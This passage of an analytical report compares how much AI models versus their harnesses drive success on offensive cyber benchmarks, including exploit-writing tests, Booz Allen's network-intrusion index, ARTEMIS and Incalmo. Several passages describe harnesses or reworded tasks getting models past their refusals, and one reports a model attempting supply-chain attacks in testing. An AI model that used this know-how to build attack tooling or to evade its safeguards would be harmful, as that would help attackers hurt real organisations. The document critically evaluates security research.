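| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |

Each model ran in its recommended harness, so the harness was not always the same. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could therefore come partly from differences between Claude Code and Codex. But the gaps were also large between models in the same harness. In Codex, GPT-5.5 more than doubled GPT-5.4's total, and in Claude Code, Mythos Preview had 157 successes to Opus 4.6's 15. Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file, although Cheng and colleagues say all models had identical prompts. Such a file could account for some of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, but a tenfold gain from one would be surprising.

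Attackers don't care whether they get in through the intended flaw. When exploits of any flaw count, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from about tenfold to sixfold, and its lead over GPT-5.5 almost disappears.

The defences explain much of the difference between that near tie and ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 had no full exploits in the common harness. With the defences on, Mythos Preview still solved 17 of ExploitGym's V8 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved three, which is close to the ExploitBench result. Mythos Preview's advantage was largest against well-defended software.

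When Anthropic allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Opus 4.7 spent only 14 minutes per task on average, often because it decided that the flaw could not be exploited. A harness that pushed it to keep trying might have helped, though in ExploitBench the nudges gained Opus 4.7 only one flaw outside the sandbox.

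A harness can also use more than one model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both solved 91 of the tasks, and a harness that ran both models on every task would have solved 186, which is 29 more than Mythos Preview did. But running both means paying for two attempts at each task, and a second attempt with Mythos Preview might also have solved some of those 29.

Dividing the totals by 898 may understate the models' success, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent allow an attacker to run code when the defences are off. If 65 per cent do, Mythos Preview exploited about 27 per cent of the exploitable flaws.

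### Two bugs in Firefox

The 181 Firefox exploits that Anthropic reported in April come from a test with a fixed setup, described in the system card for Mythos Preview. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and must use one of them to run code and copy a secret file. The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, so a success would not be enough to take over a real user's computer. Each model had five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all.

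The web page *Firefox 147* lists the values from Anthropic's charts. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 181 attempts (72.4 per cent) and Opus 4.6 in two (0.8 per cent).

Almost all the successful attempts used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model had started from. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without crashes from those two bugs:

| Model | Full code execution, all bugs | Full code execution, two bugs removed | At least partial control, two bugs removed |
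|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

The 72.4 per cent therefore mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview recognises and exploits two unusually useful Firefox bugs, not its chance of exploiting a typical one. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one, a much smaller lead than 181 to two.

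Even without the two bugs, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 85.2 per cent of attempts, about eleven times as often as Opus 4.6. An attacker with many crashes may need only one that works, so the ability to pick the best one is valuable in itself.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. A model that followed the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's April level in about November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

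Mythos Preview was therefore very probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Epoch AI also found that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 had relied on tests of an early version, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

The index is not fully independent of the other results, because much of Mythos Preview's lead on it comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). In an updated version of SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. That lead is far smaller than its lead on ExploitBench.

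The index can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's either, because Epoch AI took its scores from many testers, who used different harnesses and allowed different numbers of attempts. The index is a good guide to how quickly tested systems have improved, but measuring how much of that improvement came from the model requires tests that held the harness fixed.

### Newer models

By September, newer models had outperformed Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 in Lee and Brumley's common harness, with and without nudges, and it achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs (54 per cent). Mythos Preview had done so on 51 per cent of the flaws, with six attempts at each.

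The Firefox test shows a similar rise. Mythos 5 wrote full exploits in 88.4 per cent of attempts, Mythos 5.1 in 98.0 per cent and Opus 5 in 52.4 per cent. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports 8.8 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8, apparently on the same test, since it also lists the 88.4 per cent figure. If so, Anthropic's Opus models went from rarely exploiting these bugs to doing so about half the time in a single release.

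OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that production safeguards were off and that the score combines the capabilities shown over five attempts at each flaw, so a perfect score does not mean that every attempt succeeded.

Astra may also have seen some of the answers during training, since the flaws and some of their exploits are public. OpenAI shared this concern and built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0 per cent on it and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5 per cent. This gap between the models is more informative than Astra's drop from 100 to 39 per cent. The new flaws may be harder and the two scores may count different things, so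 the drop does not measure how much Astra had memorised. OpenAI also says Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol, so its lead does not come from producing more output.

OpenAI's tests on complete browsers support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol could find bugs in Chromium and Firefox and build parts of an exploit, but did not produce a full working chain by itself. In tests led by experts, Astra built a chain that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, but only if it has "the right tools and access", so even a model this strong depends on its harness.

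Something other than the model may have had a large effect on one later score. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95 per cent on ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues had measured 13.4 per cent for the same model and 17.5 per cent for Mythos Preview. A better harness could have caused the increase, but so could more time, more attempts or different scoring. A change in the set of tasks explains little of it. Anthropic describes a later version with 869 tasks instead of 898, but even if GPT-5.5 had solved none of the 29 missing tasks, its original score would rise only to 13.8 per cent. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 per cent, so further training for security work also seems to have helped.

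### Better harnesses for weaker models

Those who think the harness matters more can fairly reply to all these results that a test with a fixed harness measures only how much the model matters in that harness, and that few of these tests tried to build the best harness for the weaker models. The ExploitBench harness is a program of about 1,300 lines that shows the model at most 2,000 characters of any command's output and does not condense the history. Lee and Brumley describe their nudges as a test of sensitivity, not as the best way to coach each model. Wang and colleagues gave their agents no specialised tools for exploit writing and acknowledge that such tools might raise the scores.

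A purpose-built harness could give each stage to a separate agent, record what had failed, and restart from the last stage that worked. Experts could also write code for the later stages in advance. Those stages can be similar for different flaws in the same program, so ready-made code might get GPT-5.5 past the sandbox, where it nearly always stopped.

But such a harness would contain much of the skill that the test is meant to measure. Someone who already knew how to exploit V8 would have to write it and update it as Google changed the defences. Less skilled attackers would benefit only if that person sold or published it. Mythos Preview might also do better with it, as it did with the nudges outside the sandbox, where its count rose from 21 to 27.

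A fair test would run GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in both the common harness and the purpose-built one, with equal budgets, on flaws disclosed after the experts had finished their work. To match what Mythos Preview did without help, the purpose-built harness would have to raise GPT-5.5's count of full exploits from zero to 18. Codex, a general programming harness, raised it to one or two.

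## Booz Allen's test of 18 models on a live network

A working exploit is only part of an attack on a company. In September 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published *The Offensive Frontier*, which followed nine American and nine Chinese models through a whole intrusion and ranked them on a new scale, the Cyber Weapon Index. The models' results differed widely when they had almost no harness. Booz Allen then gave an attack harness to a model near the bottom of the ranking and reported that it rivalled the leader.

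### How the index works

Each model controlled a real attacking machine and issued one command at a time. Booz Allen gave the models no menu of tools or supporting software, to measure their own ability. This setup still counts as a minimal harness, but it was the same for every model.

The target was a company-style network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Computers in the network belong to a "domain", and a domain administrator can control nearly all of them. Booz Allen divides the intrusion into seven stages: scanning the network, getting in, establishing a lasting foothold, obtaining passwords, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, and taking control of the domain. Each model attempted the intrusion both with and without a stolen employee login.

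A transcript can indicate that a model has taken over a machine when it hasn't, so Booz Allen also used network traffic, security logs and intrusion-detection sensors to score the results. It repeated each test but does not say how many times.

A second score measures discovery. The models searched for flaws in two compiled programs, which contain machine code instead of the source code programmers write. One was small and had a planted flaw. The other was a large production software library, a widely deployed kind of target, with a real flaw that nobody had reported. The index is the average of the discovery and intrusion scores.

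### The ranking

The table shows ten of the 18 models.

| Rank | Model | Discovery | Intrusion | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Control of the domain | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Control of the domain | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Other machines | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Control of the domain | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Other machines | 38 |
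| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Control of the domain | 37 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Passwords | 36 |
| 11 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | Getting in | 17 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Getting in | 13 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | None | 4 |

All the models except Qwen3-Coder got into the network, and four took control of the domain, but Booz Allen credits only Mythos with being able to carry out the whole attack. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, found this confusing and concluded from another chart that a model had to take control reliably to get full credit. Mythos took control in every attempt when it had the stolen login. It also succeeded without one, while Booz Allen says all the other models failed.

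A model can have a higher intrusion score than one that reached a later stage. Opus 4.8 scored 50 without getting past the password stage, while GLM-5.2 scored 47 and took control of the domain. This is probably because the score reflects all of a model's attempts and the stage reflects its best one.

Intrusion scores ranged from 9 to 86 in the same minimal harness, and Mythos scored 30 points higher than the next best model. This is strong evidence that the model matters inside a network when the attacker has little else to rely on. The range is less informative than Mythos's lead because the test included some much weaker models that a serious attacker would have no reason to choose.

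The discovery scores are harder to trust. Booz Allen writes that models of every kind scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw, but eight of the 18 have a discovery score of zero, which contradicts this if the planted flaw counted toward that score. Booz Allen also states that all nine frontier models it tested through their providers scored zero on the real flaw, but then says that Anthropic's frontier models identified it and Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out this contradiction and suggests that the zero describes the scoring and not every attempt. That might be right, but Booz Allen does not explain the contradiction.

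Sanabria, who writes about security for defenders, liked the simplicity of the intrusion test. Real attacks are usually simpler than the puzzles in hacking competitions, and many victims have Microsoft networks with few internal barriers. He also saw little evidence that criminals were turning to unknown flaws, since the old ones still work. If he is right, the intrusion score is the better guide to most cybercrime.

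### One sentence about a harness

People who think the harness matters more than the model can cite the second test. Booz Allen describes its result in one sentence: "when paired with an attack harness, Claude Sonnet rivaled Claude Mythos' performance." The only Sonnet model in the ranking is Sonnet 5, in 15th place. Elsewhere Booz Allen writes that "relatively simple supporting software" was enough to close the gap for "less-capable models", but it names none besides Sonnet.

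Booz Allen does not identify the harness, describe its parts, or report Sonnet's score, the number of runs, or their cost. "Rivaled" could mean that Sonnet took control of the domain in every attempt, as Mythos did with the stolen login, or only once.

The harness was probably tested on the intrusion half of the index, since the surrounding discussion is about completing an intrusion. Mythos led Sonnet by 59 points on that half. The 67-point gap that The Next Web describes as "closed by plumbing" is the difference between their overall scores, 80 and 13, and more than half of it comes from discovery, where Mythos scored 74 and Sonnet scored 0. If the harness raised Sonnet's intrusion score to 86 and did nothing for discovery, Sonnet's index would be 43, moving it from 15th place to fourth, still well behind Mythos.

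Even a jump of that size on the intrusion test would be remarkable, and it could have at least three explanations. Booz Allen's is that a harness helps a model stay focused, recover from mistakes and connect single actions into a long operation. This is plausible for a model that can do each step but loses track of the whole operation.

The harness could also have contained much of the attack. Methods for taking over an Active Directory network are well known, and a programmer can automate many of them. Booz Allen sells a product, Vellox Striker, that does something like this. The company's *Emulate the AI-powered adversary to assess critical security gaps with Vellox Striker* includes a timeline in which the product tries exploits for known flaws after 90 seconds, extracts passwords after two minutes and controls the domain after four. Nothing indicates that Striker was the harness in the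 test, but if the harness had similar routines, Sonnet may have had few decisions to make. Running the same harness with Qwen3-Coder, or with no model, would show how much Sonnet contributed.

A third possible explanation is Sonnet's safeguards. Booz Allen notes that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out when given specialised tools or a differently worded task, but it does not report how often Sonnet refused when working alone. If refusals caused some of Sonnet's low score, the harness may have got round them without making Sonnet any better at attacking. An attacker would benefit either way. A developer could improve the safeguards if the harness gets round refusals, but that would not help if the harness adds skill.

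When Booz Allen asked for a stealthy attack, OpenAI's general model refused and a version trained for security work complied. Booz Allen infers from this, its main example, that safeguards are not a fixed property of a model. But the example compares two different models, so it shows only that their safeguards differed.

### The missing result

Booz Allen does not report giving Mythos the same harness. A full comparison would need results for both models with and without that harness, but Booz Allen gives scores for only two of these four combinations, a loose description of a third and nothing for the fourth. The published results are consistent with Mythos improving as much as Sonnet did, which would leave the gap between them unchanged. They are also consistent with Mythos not improving at all, which would mean that, on this network, the harness made up for using the weaker model.

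Filling in the fourth result might not show whether a harness helps Mythos, because Mythos had so little room to improve. By October, Claude Opus 5 had taken full control of the network in every attempt, with and without the stolen login, according to the index's web page (Booz Allen, 2026). Yet the highest American intrusion score was still 86, the same as Mythos's in September, so 86 may be close to the maximum score for taking over this network. Six stages out of seven would give 86 per cent, although Booz Allen does not publish the points for each stage. To measure the harness's effect on Mythos, Booz Allen would need to use a harder network or compare how long the attacks take, what they cost and how many alarms they set off.

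Booz Allen concludes that an attack harness can matter "as much as—or more than—the model itself". Its test offers some support for "as much as", because adding this harness to Sonnet 5 seems to have helped about as much as switching to Mythos. Nothing in the report supports "more than", which would require the harness to help more than the better model did.

Booz Allen also extends the result to models it did not test this way. It acknowledges that it does not know how far Chinese or open-weight models would get with a good harness, but says its results "strongly suggest" that fully capable combinations already exist. Sonnet's result is weak evidence for that. GLM-5.2's result is stronger evidence, because this open-weight model sometimes took control of the domain without any attack harness. Suppose it succeeded in one attempt out of five. A harness that restarted it after each failure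 would succeed within ten attempts about 89 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent. They wouldn't be independent on a guarded network, because each failure could alert the defenders.

### A similar claim from Cato Networks

ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes an experiment in which Cato Networks reached the same conclusion as Booz Allen on an Active Directory network. Cato gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attack tools and structured guidance on what to do next. Over six scenarios, the attacks became more successful as the researchers improved the tools, context and instructions. The fastest attack went from outside the network to domain administrator in 40 minutes. Cato concluded that "the stack mattered more than the model", where the stack is essentially the harness and the guidance in it.

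The improvement across scenarios is useful evidence that the harness matters, and it is more detailed than Booz Allen's sentence about Sonnet. But the successful attacks that ReversingLabs describes all used GPT-5.5, so the harness's effect can't be compared with the effect of changing the model. The harness also fell far short of replacing skill, as only two of ten attempts succeeded completely. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who runs such attacks himself, told ReversingLabs that the model usually fails at choosing the next step and rarely at carrying out a single one. He thought a human stepping in at a few points in the 32-step attack would greatly raise the success rate. Written rules in a harness could supply some of that judgement, as could a better model.

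### Newer models

Within a week, Booz Allen reissued the report with an addendum that replaced parts of the original ranking. Sanabria reports that GPT-6 Astra became the second model, after Mythos, to complete the attack reliably. By his reading of the new chart, three others, including GLM-5.2, completed it occasionally.

By 28 October the index covered 30 models, and three had reached what Booz Allen calls autonomous frontier capability. Opus 5 ranked first, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Ember-1 entered in fourth and fifth place. The best Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which users can run on their own computers, came seventh. Its intrusion score was 70, whereas no Chinese model had scored above 47 in the original report.

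These gains came without an attack harness, so they are evidence that the model matters. In less than two months, attackers who could write only a basic loop became able to download a model that scored higher than every model in the original ranking except Mythos.

Some of the newer results reflect access restrictions more than ability. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because Booz Allen lacked the special access that their providers require, although they still helped look for flaws in compiled software. Their rankings are therefore weak evidence of what they could do for a user with that access.

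Booz Allen predicted in the original report that most models would be able to carry out the full attack within six months. A model doesn't improve after its release unless somebody trains it further, so the prediction must depend on new models, better harnesses or both. The index can track only the progress that comes from new models, because it tests every model without an attack harness.

### Is the whole system the unit of risk?

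In the press release for the report, Booz Allen (2026) put its conclusion more strongly: "The model is no longer the unit of risk. The system is." The weaker claim that testing models alone understates the risk is sound, because attackers can choose a harness that helps them, and a test without one misses whatever it adds. Anthropic has found that the scaffolding attackers build around a model is a more durable sign of the most dangerous attackers than the techniques they use. This doesn't show how much the scaffolding helps them, since skilled people would probably build better harnesses and attack more effectively in any case.

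This doesn't mean the model is now a minor part of the system. Booz Allen calls protecting the most advanced models a national-security imperative because only Mythos could exploit the real flaw in the company's discovery test. That advice would make little sense if Sonnet with a cheap harness could match Mythos at everything.

The report also switches between the two meanings of a strong harness. It first describes how an attack harness amplifies a model, then says that harness design, tool access and permissions are controls organisations can govern, but they can govern these only for their own agents.

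Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells Striker, and it used the same press release to launch Guile, a product that misleads attacking AI agents with false information. Companies have more reason to buy defences if even mediocre models are dangerous in a good harness. The report also calls for binding deadlines for proving that critical infrastructure is ready, which could bring the firm work. This doesn't make the Sonnet result false, but it is a reason to want the details that Booz Allen left out.

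Sanabria's main complaint was that the report gives no costs. An attack that costs tens of thousands of dollars in model fees might not appeal to ordinary criminals, even if it works every time. He also assumed that no security controls or human defenders were in place to stop the models. Booz Allen calls the network "defended", and it had intrusion-detection sensors, but the firm mentions the sensors only as a way of checking what the models had done.

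Booz Allen reports that coordinated measures against AI attackers, of the kind Guile provides, cut the attackers' success by more than 95 per cent. The Next Web points out that nobody outside the firm has verified this figure. If it is roughly right, a model that takes over the test network every time could fail in most attempts on an actively defended network. Booz Allen has not reported whether a harness like Sonnet's would help the model there.

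## ARTEMIS and other harnesses for attacking networks

Academic researchers have published more detail about their harnesses than Booz Allen, which did not describe the one it credits with bringing Sonnet close to Mythos. In the researchers' most realistic test, AI agents competed with professional penetration testers on a working university network.

### The university test

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI systems look for vulnerabilities in a large research university's computer science networks. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which were reachable only through a private connection. The professionals and AI systems all started with the same access as an ordinary student. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to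 ten hours.

Because real users depended on these machines, a researcher watched every agent and could stop it at any time. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether defenders would have caught the agents.

Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to exploit, and how severe it was. A critical flaw earned 8 severity points and a low-severity one earned 2. If participants only confirmed that a flaw existed, without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploit points instead of adding them all. For example, a server that still had its factory password was worth 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points to someone who logged in, and 3 − 0.6 + 8 = 10.4 to someone who only confirmed the flaw.

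| Participant | Model | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | – | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Several, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Median professional | – | – | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | – | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 |
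| MAPTA and Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |

ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, beat nine of the ten professionals when it ran several models and five when it ran GPT-5 alone. It also raised more false alarms than the professionals did. ARTEMIS cost about $59 an hour with several models and $18 with GPT-5 alone, compared with the researchers' figure of $60 for a professional.

### What ARTEMIS adds

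In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent keeps notes and a long to-do list, and starts sub-agents to investigate particular machines. Each sub-agent runs in a modified copy of Codex, with instructions ARTEMIS writes for its task. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, and the average was about three. If the supervisor stops while time remains, the harness summarises the work, clears the context window and starts a new session. A separate checking stage rejects duplicates, tries to reproduce each remaining finding, and reports the failures to the supervisor.

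The other harnesses that produced findings stopped much sooner than ARTEMIS. The agent in Codex finished in under 20 minutes, and those in CyAgent, a simpler single-agent harness, finished in just under two hours. They mostly reported problems that an ordinary network scanner would find, and according to Lin and colleagues they then lost track of the overall goal. ARTEMIS could assign a sub-agent to each promising lead while the main search continued, whereas one of the best professionals noted an interesting server and never went back to it.

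A harness's tools also limit what its model can find. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw in a remote-control system for Windows computers. ARTEMIS missed it because it could not use graphical interfaces well. The professionals gave up on an older server when their browsers would not load its login page, but ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

The researchers also gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that it had missed. With GPT-5, it found each of them with at least one of the five levels of hint. GPT-5 could therefore carry out the necessary steps, but often failed to recognise where a vulnerability might be.

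### Harness and model effects in the university test

GPT-5 scored 14.6 points higher in ARTEMIS than in Codex, and 33.8 points higher than in CyAgent. It scored zero in MAPTA, a harness for attacking websites, because it refused. Sonnet 4 also refused and scored zero in Claude Code, but it worked without refusing in ARTEMIS. These results show that a harness can get round safeguards, but the zeros don't measure how well the models could attack.

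The lead over Codex is fragile. GPT-5 in ARTEMIS earned 28 of its 53.2 points from factory passwords on two servers of the same make, which the researchers counted as separate findings. If they had counted them as one finding, its score would have been 39.2, almost the same as in Codex, though the Codex score might have dropped under that rule too. The researchers also designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing an agent's work on this network with a professional's. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS had an advantage over the other harnesses.

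ARTEMIS also ran for far longer. Longer runs generally help, as UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found on simulated networks. But the agents in Codex and CyAgent stopped on their own, so the ARTEMIS harness is partly responsible for keeping its model working for ten hours. Repeatedly restarting Codex with its earlier notes until ten hours had passed would show how much ARTEMIS's other features contribute.

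Switching from GPT-5 to the mixed models added 42 points in ARTEMIS, while switching from GPT-5 to Sonnet 4 added only 4.2 in CyAgent. These four scores nearly form the two-by-two grid that a fair comparison needs. They suggest that the better models helped much more in the better harness, a positive interaction of about 38 points.

The mixed version used Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and rotated five models, including Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as supervisor. Lin and colleagues attribute the 42-point gap to stronger models. Sonnet 4 alone probably does not explain it, because it had scored 35 per cent on Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from hacking competitions, while GPT-5 scored 45.9 per cent in the same harness. Rotating the supervisors, which is partly a feature of the harness, may have helped. Each combination also has only one score, so chance could account for some of the gap.

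### Incalmo

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper first titled *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, describes an earlier harness of the same name that gives the model less to do. The model chooses among five high-level actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search for information, and copy data out. Ordinary code then carries out the chosen action, using a library of exploits for known flaws. The harness stores information about the network in a database, so the model can look up a machine instead of holding every detail in its context window.

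The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some modelled on real breaches such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. They had Sonnet 4 attack each network five times. In a plain harness, where the model wrote its own commands, it reached at least one important target in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, it did so in 37, and in 28 of those it succeeded in all five attempts. With Incalmo, it reached every target in only nine networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

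Singer and colleagues also tried Incalmo with ten models on ten of the networks. Each model succeeded on six to nine of them. Together, the smaller models with Incalmo succeeded on nine networks, while the larger models in the plain harness succeeded on two. The researchers conclude that Incalmo's high-level actions matter more than a model's size.

That conclusion holds for these models on these networks, but the test could show little effect from the choice of model. Nearly all the scores in the plain harness were close to zero, and Incalmo's code did much of the difficult work. When the researchers replaced the five high-level actions with 19 more detailed ones, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. In another trial, Sonnet 3.5 carried out all the high-level actions in place of ordinary code, and it failed on all three networks tested.

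The model still contributed. Caldera, an attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, could not complete these attacks either, although it did not use Incalmo's code. The researchers also got meaningful results only from closed models. Incalmo, like IronCurtain, seems to need a model of some minimum quality.

### Incalmo's later record

The university test raises doubts about how well Incalmo works on unfamiliar networks. With GPT-5, it stalled during its initial survey of the network and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid sequence of tasks. Anthropic, which took part in the research, had acknowledged that some of Incalmo's tools were designed for the original ten test networks and that real networks would require new tools.

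Newer models depend less on Incalmo. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Sonnet 4.5 could complete attacks on a minority of the networks with only standard, open-source tools. *claude's getting better at evil* (botwerks, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model immediately recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote an exploit without looking anything up. Incalmo's library had supplied that knowledge to earlier models. But Anthropic's tests when it released Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 still found "a critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks, according to the news site CyberScoop.

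Information about the target can make a model's attacks much more successful even when its tools stay the same. *RangeFactory* (2026) gave four models the same instructions and tools on 1,148 simulated networks, with up to an hour for each attempt. The models' success rates differed substantially, but all four did considerably better when told which services the targets ran and which known flaws those services had. A harness that reliably gathers such information could therefore help both strong and weak models.

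Incalmo's original tests had no defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to two networks from the same collection and found that a small model, alias2-mini, protected the same share of targets as Opus 4.6, though the two models differed substantially in cost.

### Cato's claim about the stack

Cato Networks concluded from its test that the stack mattered more than the model, but it hardly varied the model. *The Agentic Attacker* (Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues, 2026), Cato's own account of the test, reports that Cato tried both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber but used only GPT-5.5 in the later scenarios. Guy Waizel of Cato said in CyberScoop's *Forget the model* that he believed other models would achieve similar results, but he offered no test of this.

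The agent started with the target's public address and a stolen low-level login, and had to work out the rest of the network for itself. But the 40-minute attack drew on lessons from Cato's earlier scenarios, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain, Researchers Claim*. The harness might do less well on a network its builders had not practised on. Cato also has a product to sell, and in August *Defeating the Agentic Attacker* (Waizel and Mittelman, 2026) presented a Cato defence that stopped an attacking agent before it took over the network.

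### Smaller effects on hacking puzzles

On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of the puzzles with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a difference of only about one puzzle. The same change of harness had nearly tripled its score on the university network. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS improves planning but does not give a model more security knowledge. A Cybench puzzle involves a single machine, so it requires less coordination than a large network.

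Other harnesses differ more on Cybench. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran alias2-mini in five harnesses on 33 Cybench puzzles. They chose a mid-level model because a frontier model would have solved the easy puzzles in every harness, hiding some of the differences.

| Harness | Puzzles solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
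| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Four harnesses sharing findings | 19 | $5,480 |

The best harnesses solved more than twice as many puzzles as the worst. Some of this gap is due to budget, because CAI stopped each run after $10 or 100 turns. The harnesses also solved different puzzles. Four of them (all but Mistral Vibe) solved 17 between them when they worked separately, and 19 when they could read one another's findings. The two extra puzzles could be due to chance. The combined system also cost about three times as much as Codex alone, so a fairer comparison would have given Codex three attempts at each puzzle.

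The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, CAI, GCAI and the system that combines the harnesses. The low scores of CAI and GCAI do not make the company look good, but it has an interest in the combined system doing well.

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, published in April 2026, helps show which parts of a harness matter. It tested ten models on 200 competition puzzles. Giving them an operating system with more than 100 security tools already installed raised the success rate by 9.5 points. Once the models had those tools, automatically written prompts and tips for each type of puzzle often made them do worse. Using a stronger model to plan and a weaker one to act, or the reverse, brought no meaningful benefit. The choice of model also mattered. Claude 4.5 Opus solved the most puzzles, at 59 per cent,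 followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 52 per cent.

A purpose-built harness may add little to a good general one. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built several harnesses for 30 website-hacking puzzles and compared them with Claude Code. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the specialised harnesses. All of them struggled with the same types of puzzle, where a more elaborate harness did not make up for what the models lacked.

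### Keeping access to a machine

An intruder who has broken into a machine can lose access when it restarts or when someone changes a password. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could keep their access through such events. The agents started with limited access to a compromised machine, so they did not have to break in. Each agent had three attempts at each of the benchmark's 203 tasks.

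The researchers ran every model in the same simple loop and also ran three of the models in a programming harness. The first step was to write a correct file or script. In later steps, the operating system had to accept it and keep it working after a disruption. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Model and harness | First step (%) | Whole task, as reported (%) | Whole task, blocked tasks as failures (%) |
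|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, simple loop | 58.6 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Code | 59.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simple loop | 74.9 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 78.5 | 44.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, simple loop | 62.1 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 78.7 | 43.7 | 42.4 |

Claude Code raised Sonnet 5's success at the first step by 16.6 points, but the gain shrank to 3.3 points by the end of the task. Chen and colleagues argue that programming harnesses help a model explore a machine and write files, but don't help it predict how the operating system will respond. GLM-5.2 gained almost nothing from the same harness, even at the first step.

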